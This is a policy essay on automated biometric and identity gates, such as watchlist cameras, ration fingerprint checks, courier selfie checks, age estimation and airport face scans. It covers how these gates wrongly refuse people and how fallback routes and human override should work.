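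Most of the causes the FTC alleged were in how Rite Aid ran its list. The company had enrolled tens of thousands of people, often from blurred camera pictures or photographs taken on employees' phones. It had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, and its contract with one supplier disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. It did not track how often alerts were wrong, so it could not see that one picture was setting off alerts across the country. It also instructed employees not to tell customers that it used the technology.

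Rite Aid settled, and the order banned it from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the pictures and the algorithms built from them. If the company used another biometric security system, it would have to notify people when it put them on a list and when it acted against them, investigate complaints, and answer them in writing. Under that rule, Clayton would have learned from a letter that he was on the list. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so nobody has seen how these requirements would work in practice.

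## Refusing people benefits, work and accounts

The harm from a refusal depends mainly on how badly the person needs the service, whether anyone else provides it, and how soon somebody with authority can step in. A shopper wrongly ejected from a supermarket can usually buy food elsewhere, but a mother who depends on a government ration, or a courier who earns all their income through one app, often has no alternative. Refusals of such services can last for months. Frontline staff may have no power to reverse them, and some services have no staff to ask.

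### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India's Public Distribution System supplies subsidised grain to hundreds of millions of people through licensed shopkeepers called dealers. Many states require a one-to-one check of the customer's fingerprint. The dealer enters the family's ration card number in a handheld device, and a family member presses a finger on it. The device sends the print to Aadhaar, the national identity database, which returns a match or a failure. A genuine customer can fail the check because manual work has worn down her fingertips, because the shop has no signal, or because nobody has linked her Aadhaar number to the card.

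The fingerprint check is meant to reduce leakage, the share of government grain sent to shops that never reaches households. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied its effects in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025). There, 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries began switching to fingerprint checks in 2016, in a random order. The researchers asked households what they had received and compared the answers with official records of the grain sent to the shops.

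The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage. A fingerprint proves who came to the shop but not how much grain they received, so a dealer can hand over four kilos, record five and still pass the check. The check also raised the average household's cost of collecting its ration, including time and travel, by about 17 per cent. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand received about 10 per cent less than similar households without the check.

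In 2017 the state began using the devices' records to calculate how much new grain each dealer needed. If the records implied that a dealer still had 300 kilos in stock, the state sent 300 kilos less. Leakage fell sharply, but dealers who had already sold the missing grain passed part of the cut on to their customers. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The evidence on this stage is weaker than that on the fingerprint check because the state did not introduce the newer stage in a random order.

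Andhra Pradesh, in the south, gave its officials more discretion. The same economists had earlier run a randomised study there of biometric smartcards for pensions and public works wages. Leakage fell and access did not get worse. Officials still paid people who had no card or whose fingerprint failed. In the state's ration shops, a village official could approve a sale with his own fingerprint. The research organisation IDinsight estimated in its *State of Aadhaar* report for 2017–18 that Aadhaar problems excluded 0.8 per cent of ration beneficiaries in Andhra Pradesh and 2.2 per cent in Rajasthan. The states also differ in network coverage and administration, so the override may explain only part of that gap.

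### Face matching for nutrition rations

India has since added a face check to another food programme, which gives take-home rations to pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children through about 1.4 million village centres called anganwadis. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reports that the check became compulsory for pregnant and nursing women on 1 July 2025. A worker photographs the woman with a smartphone, and an app called Poshan Tracker compares the picture with her Aadhaar photo. She also needs a one-time password sent to the phone number linked to her Aadhaar record.

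*AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes women who failed at different steps. Renu, 26, had an Aadhaar photo from when she was 18, and her husband had taken the linked phone to a building site in Delhi. Ten weeks after she gave birth, her ration stopped and her name disappeared from the list. Preeti, who was nine months pregnant and anaemic, had gone four months without a ration. She had twice travelled four kilometres to update her photo, and both times officials told her the server was down.

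These cases show that the check has cut off eligible women, but nobody has reliably counted them. Rizwan writes that nearly half of eligible people had been "locked out" by the end of 2025. This is based on a figure, also reported in Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take-home ration scheme*, that 27.9 million people, or 52.68 per cent, had received rations through face matching. But 27.9 million is 59 per cent of the 47.3 million people both articles count as eligible. Those who did not receive rations through face matching also include people whose centre had no food to hand out, as happened for two months at many centres in Jharkhand, and perhaps people whom workers served without the app.

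The government has since reported a much better figure. The South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 97.87 per cent of 43.7 million active beneficiaries had passed the identity and face checks by June 2026, leaving 932,322 who had not. The rate was 99.94 per cent in Karnataka and 74.99 per cent in Arunachal Pradesh. Two members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the checks, but the ministry did not give a number.

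A high match rate can also result from deleting the people who fail. Suppose a centre has 100 women on its list and 92 pass. If the worker removes six of the eight who fail, the rate rises to 97.9 per cent. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors pressed them to show complete results and often instructed them to remove women who repeatedly failed and add others who could pass. Rizwan spoke to just over 15 workers in three states, which is too few to show how common this is. An auditor could find out by comparing successive lists and visiting the women missing from the later ones.

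One supervisor wrote in a message that future supplies would depend on the number of people the app had authenticated. This resembles the rule that cut rations in Jharkhand, and it also penalises workers who use their own judgement. Shyamla Devi, who has run a centre since 2007, was told to remove at least four children after their mothers' checks failed. She still feeds them by stretching the food meant for the others.

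The ministry says that a woman who cannot come to the centre can nominate someone to collect her ration, that the app can match faces offline, and that a helpline operates from 9 am to 6 pm in 17 languages. The junior minister, Savitri Thakur, told parliament that a beneficiary needs to complete the match only once in her life. But the workers Rizwan interviewed describe repeated scans and say that the system removes women who stay away for long. If the workers are right, a woman who passes while pregnant may fail after the birth, when her face has changed again.

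Since an update in February 2026, pregnant and nursing women can register with other documents, such as a voter card, once a supervisor approves them. This helps women like Renu if the supervisor acts quickly. None of these measures lets the worker hand over the food while someone sorts out the record.

### Selfie checks for couriers

Delivery companies ask couriers for selfies to stop them from renting out their accounts to people who may have no right to work or may not have passed background checks. Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The Employment Tribunals' preliminary judgment *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022) sets out what he and the company each said about how he lost access.

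At 9.13 pm on 30 April 2021, Manjang received an email that permanently suspended him for sharing his account. At 11.56 pm, another message gave a different reason, that he had failed the face check. He received no evidence for either reason. He replied that the algorithm appeared to be racist and asked for a person to compare the photos. The next morning the company repeated its decision, citing "continued mismatches", and an agent named Ken told him that the decision stood.

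Uber's defence gave a third account. Couriers could choose to be checked by software or by people. If the software found a mismatch, the picture went to three human reviewers, and two of them had to agree before the company recorded a failure. Between September 2020 and April 2021, Manjang passed all 36 of his software checks and six of his seven human checks. The exception was a selfie from December 2020. Uber asked him to register a substitute courier, and when he did not, it recorded a first failure. Uber said it deactivated him in April because the times and places of four attempted logins suggested that more than one person was using the account.

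On this account, human reviewers made the error with the photo. If three reviewers make independent mistakes and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. But all three were looking at the same dark picture, so whatever misled one probably misled the others. A new selfie in better light would have been more useful than a second or third opinion.

The appeal failed because Uber's support staff did not pass Manjang's complaint to its independent review team and had no access to the face check records themselves. Uber could not establish what review, if any, had preceded Ken's message. When a reviewer examined the case, the December selfie was unavailable for privacy reasons. Since nobody could confirm the face check failure, the company restored the account on 16 September, 139 days after suspending it, but did not tell Manjang. Uber later recovered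 the photo and concluded that it probably did show him.

Manjang sued for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. He argued that the checks put Black couriers at a disadvantage, and he later extended the claim to human checks. After a hearing in May 2022, the judge refused Uber's application to throw the case out. The EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, helped to fund the claim. Its statement *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* says that a 17-day final hearing was due in November 2024. The parties settled in March 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the checks were discriminatory. The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks* reports that Uber denied that automated face verification had caused Manjang's loss of access. The EHRC criticised the company for giving him no effective route to challenge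 the decision.

Other couriers have made similar complaints. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2022) quotes the IWGB union describing a "pattern" of Black and minority ethnic couriers losing work after photo checks. Uber replied that it never deactivates anyone because of the technology alone. In the United States, ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) reports that Uber restored several drivers' accounts after they asked the television station for help. Press attention had also prompted Uber to look more closely at Manjang's case. The union reports and television cases do not show how often a courier's appeal succeeds without publicity.

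Biometric Update's *UK delivery apps increase face verification checks as widespread account sharing alleged* reports that Deliveroo and Just Eat announced daily face verification checks in July 2025, after allegations that asylum seekers were working through other people's accounts. Just Eat had previously checked monthly. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of genuine couriers, at random, and the company deactivates anyone who fails twice. This resembles Uber's rule in 2021, under which a later failure could lead to deactivation however long ago the first was. With 12 checks a year, about 0.2 per cent of genuine couriers would fail at least twice, compared with 44 per cent with 300 checks. Human review would catch some of these errors, but a company that checks more often also needs to change its deactivation rule, for example by letting old failures expire.

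### Age checks and locked accounts

An age check at a website can lock out somebody whose identity is not in doubt. Facial age estimation software, trained on photographs of people of known age, estimates a person's age from a selfie without needing a name. Its errors are large compared with the few years that separate a child from an adult. NIST tested six algorithms in 2024, and the best one's estimates for visa photographs were wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best algorithm in 2014.

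Operators therefore add a margin. If the legal age is 16, the site might accept only people whose estimated age is at least 18 and ask everyone else for other proof of age. In the invented example below, the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years, so the average absolute error is about 1.6 years.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 14-year-olds who pass | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who do not pass | 20-year-olds who do not pass |
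|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no margin) | 16% | 31% | 31% | 2% |
| 18 (two-year margin) | 2% | 7% | 69% | 16% |
| 20 (four-year margin) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 93% | 50% |

The safety margin keeps out more children, but it also fails most 17-year-olds, who are entitled to an account. It is reasonable only if people who fail can easily prove their age another way. A site that treats the age estimate as final is in effect setting a minimum age above the legal one.

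Australia has applied such checks to the largest group of people so far. Since 10 December 2025, ten social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, or risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A government-commissioned trial had found that facial age estimation wrongly placed 8.5 per cent of 16-year-olds and 2.6 per cent of 17-year-olds below 16. Even so, the regulator, eSafety, did not set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a method. According to AEI's *Identifying Under-16s for Social Media Management*, an article from a US think tank, the available methods could work together, but none was satisfactory on its own.

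The rule gives people who fail a check more rights than Manjang had. eSafety's *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs* says that platforms should let users request a review if they have been restricted by mistake, though users still have to rely on the platform to correct it. A platform may not force anyone to show government ID and must offer a reasonable alternative, including when a user disputes the result of another check.

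Published results contain much more information about children who got through than about people wrongly locked out. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report from March, says that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 since. One person may hold several accounts, and the totals do not show how many belonged to people aged 16 or over. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, the share with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but 81.5 per cent had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. It also reports that courts were due to hear challenges to the rule in November. Two thirds of parents whose child had kept an account told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked for a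 check, so many children had not needed to pass an age estimate.

eSafety also found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. If a 15-year-old has a 20 per cent chance of passing and each attempt is independent, five attempts give her a 67 per cent chance. Retries also help a 16-year-old who failed because of bad light, so abolishing them would lock out more people who are entitled to an account. A platform can allow one retry for a poor picture and then switch to a different method, such as a bank's confirmation of the user's age.

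In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks on services that allow pornography since 25 July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts facial age estimation among other methods and sets no numerical accuracy standard. Although the legal age is 18, a site might let through only people who appear to be at least 25 and send nearly all 20-year-olds to another check. Under the Act, services that carry users' posts and are likely to attract children must accept complaints from people who cannot see content because their age was wrongly assessed. The service must take appropriate action, but the Act sets no deadline, and Ofcom does not settle individual complaints.

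Some people cannot complete the step before the estimate. Many banks and identity services ask users to blink or turn their head to show that the camera is seeing a live person. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) explains how this can exclude acid attack survivors and people with conditions that affect the shape of the face. India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to blink-based checks in 2025. An iProov product that instead analyses coloured light reflected from the face had a false rejection rate of 0.14 per cent in laboratory certification, but the certificate has no separate figure for people with facial differences. The US government's Login.gov service lets people prove their identity in person, which avoids the camera.

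### Red codes for bank depositors

In each of these systems, an operator can at least correct a mistake by comparing the record with the facts. Officials can also use a gate to stop people for reasons unrelated to its purpose, as China's pandemic health codes showed. From 2020, residents carried a coloured code on their phones. Guards at stations, shops and office buildings let people with a green code through, while people with a red code had to quarantine.

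In June 2022, customers of several small rural banks in Henan province, who had been unable to withdraw their savings since April, planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Many found that their Covid health codes had turned red although they had no link to an outbreak. Some had not travelled to the city and had only scanned one of its QR codes from elsewhere. The city's disciplinary authorities later said that officials had changed the codes of 1,317 depositors without authorisation, and punished five officials.

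A negative virus test could not help these people, because infection had not caused their red codes. The guard at the station could see only the colour, and the officials who controlled the codes were misusing them. A log of who changed each code and why would have exposed the misuse, if someone outside the pandemic office could read it.

### How long a refusal can be justified

Switching providers helps a refused person only if the new provider does not use the same check. A courier whose face has changed since an injury may fail the face checks at Uber Eats, Deliveroo and Just Eat. A bank customer who fails a check because they cannot blink gains nothing by switching to a bank that uses the same software. When a company or government adopts a check that its competitors or neighbouring agencies already use, it needs a stronger fallback route than the first adopter did.

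A refusal is harder to justify the longer the person must wait for a review. Let p be the probability that a person who fails the check is an impostor, L the loss from serving an impostor, h the harm to a genuine person for each day without the service, and d the number of days until a review. Refusing causes less expected harm than serving only if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × h × d. For a monthly food ration, a genuine family loses at least as much by going without as the state loses by feeding an impostor. Refusing the ration is therefore justified only if more than half of the people who fail the check are impostors, and nobody has published evidence of that for India's face checks.

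A delivery company has a better argument for an immediate suspension, because a stranger using someone else's account may endanger customers, which makes L large. That can justify suspending a courier for the hour it takes to get a new selfie and have a person check it. But the harm to a genuine courier grows with every day without pay, so a suspension that was reasonable on the evening of 30 April would have been much harder to defend a week later.

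## Deciding what the gate may do alone and offering another way through

Weighing only refusal against service leaves out several other choices that most gates allow the operator. A ration dealer could hand over the grain and report the failed fingerprint. The barrier in Hanneke's lane could have stayed shut for two minutes while an officer walked over.

### Six responses to a doubtful case

The table runs from the mildest response to the harshest.

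| Response | Example | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit and log | A new watchlist camera records its matches for a month while everyone walks in | The operator learns how often its flags are right | Nobody reads the log, or the operator keeps pictures of innocent people |
| Alert staff | A guard compares the two pictures while the shopper carries on | A person judges the match before the shopper notices anything | The guard takes the alert as proof |
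| Ask for a second check | A receptionist takes the temperature of a visitor whom the thermal camera flagged | A short test clears most people | The second test has the same fault as the first |
| Admit provisionally | A village worker hands over this month's ration and reports the faulty record | Nobody goes without, and the operator's loss has a limit | The operator cannot undo the admission, as with a flight |
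| Hold | A traveller waits at the barrier for an officer | A few minutes' delay can prevent a grave mistake | Nobody comes |
| Refuse | A stadium turns away a banned visitor after checking his identity card | The evidence is strong and admission would be dangerous | The person loses something that an apology cannot restore |

An operator should know what share of its flags are correct before it does more than log them, and a precise estimate takes many cases. If staff review 100 logged flags and find 33 correct, the true share could be anywhere from about 24 to 43 per cent. If they review 400 and find the same share correct, the range narrows to about 29 to 38 per cent. Logging reduces privacy, since the log holds the faces of people who have done nothing, but the operator can be open about it. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) says that when it temporarily keeps photographs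 to test its software, signs announce the test, and travellers who decline get the standard identity check without losing their place in line.

A second check helps only if it can succeed where the first one failed. Turning on a lamp, checking a document or phoning someone who knows the person helps much more than taking another selfie in the same bad light.

Provisional admission suits services that people need at once and that operators hand out in small portions. If an impostor collects a month's grain, the state loses only that month's grain. A social media platform could let a user of uncertain age read posts but not exchange messages until someone has reviewed the case. A delivery company has less room for provisional admission because of the risk to its customers.

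A hold needs a time limit, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens when it runs out. At a border, the barrier can stay shut while the traveller moves to the front of the officer's queue. At a ration shop, the dealer should hand over the food, because a hold that lasts until closing time has the same effect as a refusal.

### When a flag justifies a refusal

A simple rule gives the minimum evidence for turning someone away. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, R the cost of a wrong refusal and A the cost of a wrong admission. Refusing everyone with such a flag costs (1 − p) × R per person on average, because the operator is wrong about a share 1 − p of them. Admitting them all costs p × A. Refusal is the cheaper of the two when

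(1 − p) × R < p × A, which is the same as p > R / (R + A).

The comparison for rations and couriers was a special case in which R was the daily harm times the number of days. If a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm and a wrong admission does 1.5, a flag justifies refusal only if it is right more than 1 / 2.5, or 40 per cent, of the time. A flag that is right one time in three doesn't, because refusing does 0.67 units of harm per person on average and admitting does 0.50.

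A second check can do better than both. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and clears 95 per cent of the wrong ones. The remaining mistakes then cost about 0.08 per person, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.42. It also settles most cases. A confirmed flag is right 90 per cent of the time, well above the bar, so the operator may refuse the person, while a cleared flag is right only 5 per cent of the time.

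The operator has to say how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one wrong admission. It doesn't have to put a value in pounds on a missed flight, because only the relative harm of the two errors matters.

| Wrongful refusals accepted to prevent one wrong admission | Flags must be right more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the time |
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 49 | 2% |

At the invented passport lane with two impostors and 100 false rejections a day, about 2 per cent of the rejected travellers are impostors. Refusing them on the machine's result alone would make sense only if one impostor did as much harm as about 50 missed flights, and even then two minutes of an officer's time would be a much smaller loss than either mistake. At the concert hall, the flags were right 47 per cent of the time with a list of 1,000 faces and 8 per cent with 10,000. If at least 40 per cent of flags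 must be right to justify turning people away at the door, the shorter list meets that bar and the longer one does not, although the software is the same.

The rule is easy to abuse, because the operator sets the costs and the refused person bears most of R. A shop that loses a voucher and one customer may put the cost of a wrongful ejection at 0.1 instead of 1. The bar then drops from 40 to about 6 per cent, and the shop can justify ejecting people even if 15 of every 16 flags are wrong. Operators should therefore write down both costs before the gate opens and give people likely to be refused a say in them. Landau and colleagues similarly recommend that people a government system will affect help design it, starting with the first discussions of its scope.

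An average can also hide differences between groups. If flags are right 60 per cent of the time for one group and 30 per cent for another, the overall figure may meet the threshold even though every refusal in the second group is based on a flag that falls below it.

How much a refusal harms someone also depends on facts the gate does not have. It harms Hanneke more if she has fifty minutes to spare than if she has five hours, and it harms a shopper collecting a prescription more than one buying crisps. This is the main reason to limit what the machine does alone. It can safely open the barrier, write a log entry, alert staff, ask for another picture or hold someone for a few minutes, since a person nearby can undo any of these in time. A refusal should wait for someone who can ask the person what they stand to lose. A login page has no such staff on hand, so it should give provisional access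 until a reviewer has decided.

### Another way through

A fallback route gives people a way through that does not depend on the automated check, whether the machine has failed them or they do not want to use it. The best-documented example is at TSA checkpoints, where a camera compares the traveller with the photo on their identity document. According to TSA's *Facial Recognition and Digital Identity Solutions*, a web page for travellers, the scan is optional, and anyone who tells the officer they do not want a photograph keeps their place in line. If the software finds no match, an officer checks the document in the usual way.

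The Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against harm from AI, asked travellers whether this works in practice. It put a questionnaire on its website and shared it through social media, email and newsletters. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analyses 420 responses about flights from 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Ninety-nine per cent of respondents said that officers had not told them they could opt out, and four people reported that an officer had asked for their consent. In addition, 55.5 per cent had not seen a sign about opting out, and 74 per cent said they had received no clear information about the programme.

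These percentages do not describe US travellers in general. The campaign that distributed the questionnaire was also telling people about their right to refuse, and 237 of the 411 who answered the question had asked to opt out, surely a far larger share than among all passengers. People with a bad experience also had more reason to reply. But travellers who already knew about the option were probably more likely to look for a sign, so the share who missed it may be higher among ordinary passengers. The 99 per cent figure is the least surprising, because the TSA relies mainly on signs to inform people. In a 2020 privacy assessment, the agency recognised the risk that passengers would not know about the photograph, but considered the signs and the obvious act of posing enough to address it.

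Of the 237 travellers who asked to opt out, 195 said they had succeeded, 29 said they had failed and 13 could not tell. According to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's 'facial recognition experiment'*, two industry associations told a Senate committee that travellers can "easily opt-out", and these results support that claim. They are also consistent with Miller (2026), who wrote in late November in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* that travellers can still decline, "almost certainly without any major repercussions".

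Most of the difficulty lies with the 174 people who did not ask. Of these, 83 did not know they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had the chance, 35 felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences, and eight simply answered no. The most common failure is that people do not know about the fallback route. It is also the easiest to fix, because an officer can ask "photo or manual check?" in two seconds.

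Delays also discourage people who know they can opt out. The TSA promises in a fact sheet that declining will not take longer, but 27 respondents reported extra manual screening after they opted out, and one of them missed a flight partly because of the delay. At San Francisco, an officer sent a traveller to a colleague who did not have the right tool either, and the traveller waited about ten minutes for someone to fetch it.

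Of the 192 travellers who described how officers had treated them, 130 reported something negative, such as ridicule or raised voices, and 64 reported respect, with two reporting both. Treatment varied even within one airport. At Las Vegas in March 2025, one traveller who opted out heard "That's fine, you just have to tell me", while another watched an officer rope off the lane, waited ten minutes in all and was advised to allow the photo next time. A route that singles people out in front of a queue will attract few users, and the operator may take the low numbers as proof that everybody is content with the camera.

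Cost is another barrier. According to Tulsa International Airport, since February 2026 travellers without an accepted identity document have had to pay $45 if they want the TSA to try to confirm their identity another way. The process takes 10 to 15 minutes on average and can take 30 or more. Travellers who decline it may not get to their flight. The fee doesn't apply to people who only refuse the camera, but it does apply to someone whose wallet was stolen that morning.

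A fallback can also disappear when the operator removes staff from the gate. ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026) reports that three major US airports have installed eGates for passengers in the TSA's faster lanes. The agency's instruction to tell the officer is little help in a lane where no officer stands beside the camera.

Some travellers have good reason to decline facial recognition. The US Department of Homeland Security's own inspector general found a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' data, Cope and Ladun (2026) report in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, a post for the digital rights group EFF. The detailed findings are classified, so travellers cannot judge how serious the weakness is.

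### Who has to ask

People who miss the sign get whichever check is the default, either a camera scan they might have declined or a manual check that may be slower. A bill in the US Senate, the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, would make the manual check the default and let travellers choose the camera. Airlines objected that it would undermine security modernisation. The committee took the bill off its schedule at the last minute, and the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, said the bill was not ready.

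China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security and in force since 1 June 2025, forbid operators to use face recognition as the only way of verifying identity if another method can serve the same purpose. Operators must give anyone who does not consent an alternative that is "reasonable, convenient, and fast", and may not mislead or coerce people into a scan by claiming that it improves the service. The Star's *China tightens security management over facial recognition* (2025) describes public concern about compulsory face scans at hotel check-ins and the entrances to housing estates.

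The alternative must be "fast", so an operator cannot offer a desk with a two-hour queue, as many opt-out policies would allow. But the Measures set no time limit, and other national regulations can override the duty to offer an alternative. The duty also does not cover watchlist cameras, because the Measures define identity verification as a one-to-one comparison. Watchlist cameras must be necessary for public security and clearly signposted, but a shopper who objects to one can only stay outside.

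### How many officers the fallback needs

A fallback route works only if enough people staff it. Suppose 3,000 passengers an hour use a bank of gates, the gates refer 8 per cent of them to an officer, and each referral takes 90 seconds. Those 240 referrals would take 21,600 seconds of work an hour, enough to occupy six officers continuously. Six officers would therefore have no spare time for difficult cases, breaks or several people arriving together.

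The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that people arrive at random around a steady average rate and that checks vary in length.

| Officers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before the check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | Grows for as long as the rush lasts |
| 7 | 86% | 55 seconds |
| 8 | 75% | 16 seconds |
| 9 | 67% | 6 seconds |

With six officers, the queue grows without end. A seventh cuts the wait to about a minute, and an eighth cuts that by more than two thirds. Eight officers are idle for a quarter of their time, but removing two of them would bring the queue back. Real arrivals are less regular than the formula assumes, because aircraft land in clusters. If low sun pushes referrals up to 10 per cent for an hour, six officers clear 240 of the 300 people referred, and the last of the remaining 60 waits a quarter of an hour. Better lighting that cut referrals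 from 8 to 6 per cent would save the work of one and a half officers.

People who opt out add to this work. If 2 per cent of passengers decline the camera, officers must check another 60 people an hour, which takes one and a half more officers. An operator that has staffed the desk only for failed matches therefore has a reason to keep the opt-out sign small. The length of each check matters just as much. If every referral took 12 minutes, the average for the paid identity check at US airports, the same 240 people would need 48 officers.

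Operators can test the route before opening and at random afterwards. Landau and colleagues recommend testing the means of contesting a decision with realistic cases before a government system goes into use. At a gate, an operator could send a colleague with an old passport photo through the lane at six in the morning and time how long somebody takes to come.

### What the refused person should be told and given

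Whatever notices the law requires, a refused person needs to know the kind of reason, who decided and what they can do about it now. They also need something to take away. Hanneke's lane could print this:

| Item | Hanneke's slip |
|---|---|
| Kind of reason | The camera could not match your face with your passport photo. This happens to many genuine travellers. |
| Who decided | Software. No officer has looked at your case yet. |
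| What to do now | Go to desk 4, which is open. Show your passport and this slip. The wait is about 3 minutes. |
| Record | 14 March, 17.52, lane 7, reference number |
| Later | Where to complain or correct a record, and by what date |

The wording matters, because "identity not confirmed" sounds like an accusation, while "could not match your face" describes a failed comparison. Landau and colleagues want a notice to be detailed enough for people to understand how the agency reached its decision and what they must present to contest it. They also want the process to work for people who speak different languages and have different levels of education. A slip with a few standard sentences is easy to translate, and a ration dealer can fill it in by hand when the network is down.

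The reference number should let a reviewer rerun the same comparison and get the same result. Landau and colleagues consider a decision contestable only if it can be reproduced in this way.

A dated record also commits the operator to the reason it gave. Uber gave Manjang three different explanations, and with a record from the first evening he could have held the company to one of them. The record also preserves cases that are missing from the operator's own statistics. A village worker may delete the registration of a woman who keeps failing the face check, but her slip still shows that she came on a certain day and left without food.

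### Whether reasons help wrongdoers

Giving reasons for a refusal can help the people a gate is meant to stop. An impostor who learns that he scored 0.60 against a cut-off of 0.62 knows that a slightly better lookalike would get through. A man who learns that a police entry stopped him may warn his associates or change his route. Operators avoid both risks by giving no reason.

Not telling rejected travellers why they were refused also does harm, and at a passport lane almost all of it is to genuine travellers. In the example, the gate rejects 50 of them for every impostor. Most of the information that would help them is of little use to an impostor, who already knows that the photo is not his and so learns nothing from the message "the camera could not match your face".

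Under partial disclosure, the refused person learns the category of reason for the refusal, such as a poor picture, an unreadable document, a record that needs checking or a house rule. The operator withholds the score, the cut-off and the source of a police entry, but shows them to a reviewer who can reverse the decision. A limit on retries stops people from using the categories to test the system.

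If only suspects receive a vague reason, the vagueness reveals that they are suspects, so the slip has to use the same words, "a record needs checking", for a police entry and for a mistyped digit. A traveller with a mistyped digit then learns less from the slip than she could, but an officer who has opened the record can tell her the rest a few minutes later. The objection matters little for most shops, because a shoplifter whom staff stop at the door already knows why, while an innocent shopper needs the explanation.

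### Whether some gates should stay in human hands

The case against automating a gate is strongest where people cannot do without the service behind it. An automated gate saves money by reducing the staff who would also run the fallback route. As the machine works better for most users, a desk for the rest becomes harder to justify, so the people it fails end up with the least help. The empty referral desks at Heathrow show how easily that help can be missing.

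Automation also makes misuse easier. Where guards check passengers, an official who wants to keep protesters off the trains has to persuade hundreds of them, and some may refuse or talk to a journalist. With China's health codes, a few officials could stop the Henan bank depositors by changing the colour of their codes. Buolamwini and colleagues want the TSA to halt its face scans pending public debate. They argue that people who grow used to the cameras at airports may be less able to resist them elsewhere.

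Landau and colleagues advise designers always to consider leaving a decision unautomated, and to build in a way out in case the system proves too hard to contest, but they do not call for a ban. China's Measures prohibit face recognition devices in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms and toilets. Those bans protect privacy more than access, but they show that a government that uses the technology widely can still rule it out in some places.

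Defenders of automation reply that human doorkeepers discriminate too, and the evidence for this is good. In 2000 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined customs searches of air passengers in the 1998 fiscal year. Among the US citizens they frisked, officers were about nine times as likely to X-ray Black women as white women, although the X-rays were less than half as likely to find contraband on the Black women. Face recognition can also outperform human screeners at matching faces with identity documents, according to the US government's civil liberties watchdog (reported in the Washington Times, 2025). Staff vary a good deal in how well they judge faces, but software's errors can at least be counted. Buolamwini and colleagues quote figures from the same watchdog showing that one-to-one software used by the TSA wrongly rejected 0.21 per cent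 of West African travellers, 9 per cent more than the average across groups.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because the customs officers were choosing whom to suspect, while the software only compares two pictures. Replacing an officer with a passport lane removes that officer's discretion, but a watchlist camera reintroduces discretion because a shop employee decides who goes on the list. Every referred traveller also meets an officer, so a biased officer can add to the harm of a camera that works badly for some groups.

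A rule that lets the machine admit people but leaves every refusal to a person addresses many of the concerns about both automated and human decisions. Most users never face a doorkeeper's prejudice, and an officer who refuses someone must record the reason and their own name. The rule works only if staff with the authority to decide are present whenever the gate is open. A ration shop or village centre that cannot provide such staff should not use the automated check to decide who gets food. The rule also does not help when officials falsify the record, as they did in Henan. That risk is a reason not to build a gate that a whole population must pass to travel or buy food, however accurate its check.

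## Giving a person the power to overrule the gate

Leaving every refusal to a person helps Hanneke Bruin only if the officer at desk 4 can judge her case well and is free to open the barrier. Experiments show that people often misjudge strangers' faces, and that a machine's answer sways them even when it is wrong.

### What the person at the desk needs

An override needs a person who is present, is allowed to open the barrier without asking a superior, has time to look, and has evidence that the machine did not use. The employer also must not punish an honest decision to admit someone who later turns out to be a problem.

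Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues reach a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) by asking when human supervision of a system reduces risk. The supervisor needs causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the case), self-control (she can keep her attention on it and carry out her decision) and fitting intentions (she wants to prevent the harm). In the cases described earlier, the Uber support staff who answered Manjang lacked epistemic access because they could not see the face check records. An Indian village worker may know a mother by sight but lack causal power because she has no authority to record the mother's ration.

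Time is short at most gates. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, mention targets of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller at passport control. A refused traveller may need longer, because the officer has to compare faces, look at another document and perhaps read a record. Sterz and colleagues add that a very short time limit can remove the power to intervene, for example when the override button appears on screen for only a moment.

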